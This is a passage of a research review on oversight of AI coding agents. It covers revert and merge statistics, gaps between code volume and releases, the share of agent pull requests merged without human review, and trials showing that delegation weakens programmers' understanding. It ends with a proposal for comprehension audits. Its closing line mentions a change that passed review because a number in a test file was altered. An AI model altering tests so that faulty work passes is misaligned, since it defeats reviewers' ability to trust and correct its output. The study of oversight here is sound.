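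Rapid growth also hides faults that are discovered late. Tripling in a little over a year means growing by about 9% a month. If people typically discover a fault three months after the merge, April's reverts undo January's changes, but the revert rate divides them by April's total, which is nearly 30% larger than January's. The share of bad changes could then rise by the same proportion without the revert rate rising.

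According to the researchers' model, bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company grew 2.6-fold with AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. This is a reason for suspicion, because when an agent can write a repair in minutes, a developer may fix a fault where she would once have reverted the whole change. But the extra fixes may also address years-old defects that nobody had time for. He and colleagues couldn't tell the two kinds of fix apart without the company's records of reported problems.

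They checked whether developers opened a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. Within 7 or 14 days, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. This test misses fixes by anyone else and faults that take more than two weeks to surface.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The evidence supports that, because code that broke the product within days would have led to more reverts. But flat reverts are only weak evidence against slower damage, such as a gift-card rule that loses $10 on every sale until someone checks the accounts.

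The merge rate is also hard to interpret. It fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. With 3.1 times the volume, about five times as many pull requests went unmerged. Reviewers may have stopped more bad code, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because an agent's attempt takes them little effort.

### More code than releases

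The gap between commits and releases on GitHub suggests that much of the extra code gets held up before it reaches users. The May version of Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. It found that all the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The later revision raises the figure for commits but not the one for releases.

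For interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The researchers explain these shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At 0, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort, and at higher values one can more easily replace the other.

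A simplified, single-stage version shows what that number implies. If code *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises to 2.8, equivalent to 180% more commits, while *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a firm that has already tripled its code gains almost nothing from tripling it again unless people also put more effort into review and the later stages.

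Review is only one of those stages, and the study doesn't isolate it. Counting releases may understate what customers get, because a team that publishes one release a month could keep that schedule and put three times as many features in each. Releases also grew much less than code before agents were in use. With autocomplete, which only suggests the next lines as a developer types, lines of code rose by 228% and releases by 10%.

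App stores provide a check that doesn't depend on how teams package their releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in several of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take time to find them.

### Agent pull requests in public projects

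Company records are rare, so most research on reviewing agents' code uses public projects on GitHub. The main source is AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that researchers identify these pull requests by the agents' own accounts, labels and commit records. Code that someone pastes in from an agent without a label therefore doesn't appear.

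Most studies that use AIDev rely on a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects that at least 100 people have starred (bookmarked). About 65% of these come from OpenAI's Codex and only 459 from Claude Code. The subset appears to end around August 2025. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), a private tracker, has since counted 514,000 public pull requests marked as Claude Code's in a single week. AIDev therefore shows how people reviewed an earlier generation of agents.

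*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 61% of 11,048 decided pull requests from that generation of agents, all in projects with at least 500 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports merge rates of 61.6% for Devin, 68.0% for GitHub Copilot and 74.5% for Cursor, counting only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Developers may give the agents different kinds of work, so these rates don't rank the agents by quality.

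*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison within popular projects in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than humans'. A second comparison it cites also found lower acceptance for pull requests made with Claude Code than for those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects, which makes differences between developers a less likely explanation. Rejections checked by hand were mostly due to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A lack of response from a reviewer is as much a sign of scarce attention as of bad code.

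He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took longer to review than human-written ones when they adjusted for size and compared work by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found, however, that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than humans' for all five agents studied, even though four of them drew more comments. The most likely reason for the faster merges is that people gave agents smaller, better-defined jobs.

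Estimates of how much goes through without human review range from about a tenth to four fifths. *On Autopilot?* (2026) gives the highest.

| Source | Pull requests | Counted as unreviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged, written by a person with AI | No outside review or comment | 79.0% |
| Amplifying | 268 merged from agents, July–August 2026 | No human reviewer on GitHub | 54.5% |
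| He and colleagues | All at one company by April 2026 | No human review | 32% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 decided, 500 or more stars | No human comment | 11.3% |

Much of the range comes from differing definitions. A comment from the person who submitted a change may be enough to exclude that change from the last row, but it wouldn't count as outside review in the first. Project size also matters, because someone who works alone has no colleague to ask for a review. Amplifying's sample is small, and its page doesn't show how it chose the projects, beyond requiring that they be owned by an organisation or have at least 10 stars.

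A lack of comments on GitHub also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The developer may have read all 300 lines on her own computer before she submitted them. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that researchers can't use AIDev to distinguish pull requests that agents opened on their own from those a person asked for. In one study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites, even most rejected agent pull requests had no comment on any line of code.

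*On Autopilot?* reports that contributors who owned little of a project's code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for purely human work. The AI-assisted result is worrying because one would expect maintainers to look harder at code from someone who doesn't know the project, especially if that person may not have written it. But the comparison doesn't hold the task constant, so these contributors' changes may have been smaller.

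### What people understand of code they handed over

To measure how well people catch errors, an experimenter has to plant some. In its study of permission requests, Anthropic planted a dangerous command. The equivalent for finished work would be to hide known faults in agents' pull requests and count how many the reviewers find. Two randomised experiments from 2026 instead tested the understanding that a reviewer needs to find a fault.

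In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a code library none of them had used, which is for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where the study originated, reported that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The standardised effect was 0.74, which is large for a study of learning. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could spot and explain errors in code, and narrowest on reading code. People without AI had run into more errors and solved them on their own. Those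 with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Four participants delegated everything and averaged 39%. Four who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors did worst, at 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Across all the groups, the 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69%, much like those without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But the study randomly assigned only access to the assistant. People chose how to use it, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask good questions.

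Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was small and that participants took the quiz minutes after the task. It also describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The assistant was a chat window running on GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which people can use with less thought. Anthropic, which published the result, sells AI for coding, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

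Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a simple browser game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Agent users completed the game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, with a standardised effect above 0.8. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood less of it, so a reviewer can't tell from a good pull request whether its author understands it.

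The questions make the agent look somewhat worse for review than it may be. Students answered without seeing their code, and half the questions asked which elements or snippets it contained. Someone who has typed a function will remember it, but a reviewer can look it up. Agent users were not clearly still at a disadvantage on questions about how the website would behave if a given snippet changed, which is close to what a reviewer has to work out.

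In a second task, students had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better overall because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who copied the assignment text into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to have lower comprehension, though they had again chosen these habits themselves.

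### Whether the skill to review declines

Other trials have found conflicting average effects of AI on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which assistance improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. It also describes a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

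The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Losses in the first set were concentrated among people who asked for solutions, and gains in the second among those who asked for explanations. People in the second set who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw the same division. None of the trials assigned people to a style of use, but three separate groups of researchers found this division with different tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

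Studies without random assignment provide weaker evidence, because people who need help are more likely to ask for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of replacing practice with AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had appeared on elite contest rosters.

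This evidence concerns people acquiring a skill. A senior engineer who has reviewed code for fifteen years already has the skill, and a quiz on a new library can't show whether she loses it after two years of delegating. The risk is clearest for people who start their careers with agents and must later review agents' work. They would also have trouble noticing the problem, since people who delegate heavily to Claude report learning as much as other users.

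In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as output grew, and that the rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain the design and behaviour of the code without AI help. If nobody on the team could, development of that piece and any release that depends on it would stop until someone did.

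Because auditors would only sample the work, the cost could stay modest even as the volume of code grows. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they know they may have to answer for the result, and they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did so. An audit would expose a developer who had merged the gift-card change without reading it, but would less reliably expose one who had read it and could explain every part of the design, yet had missed the altered number in the test file.
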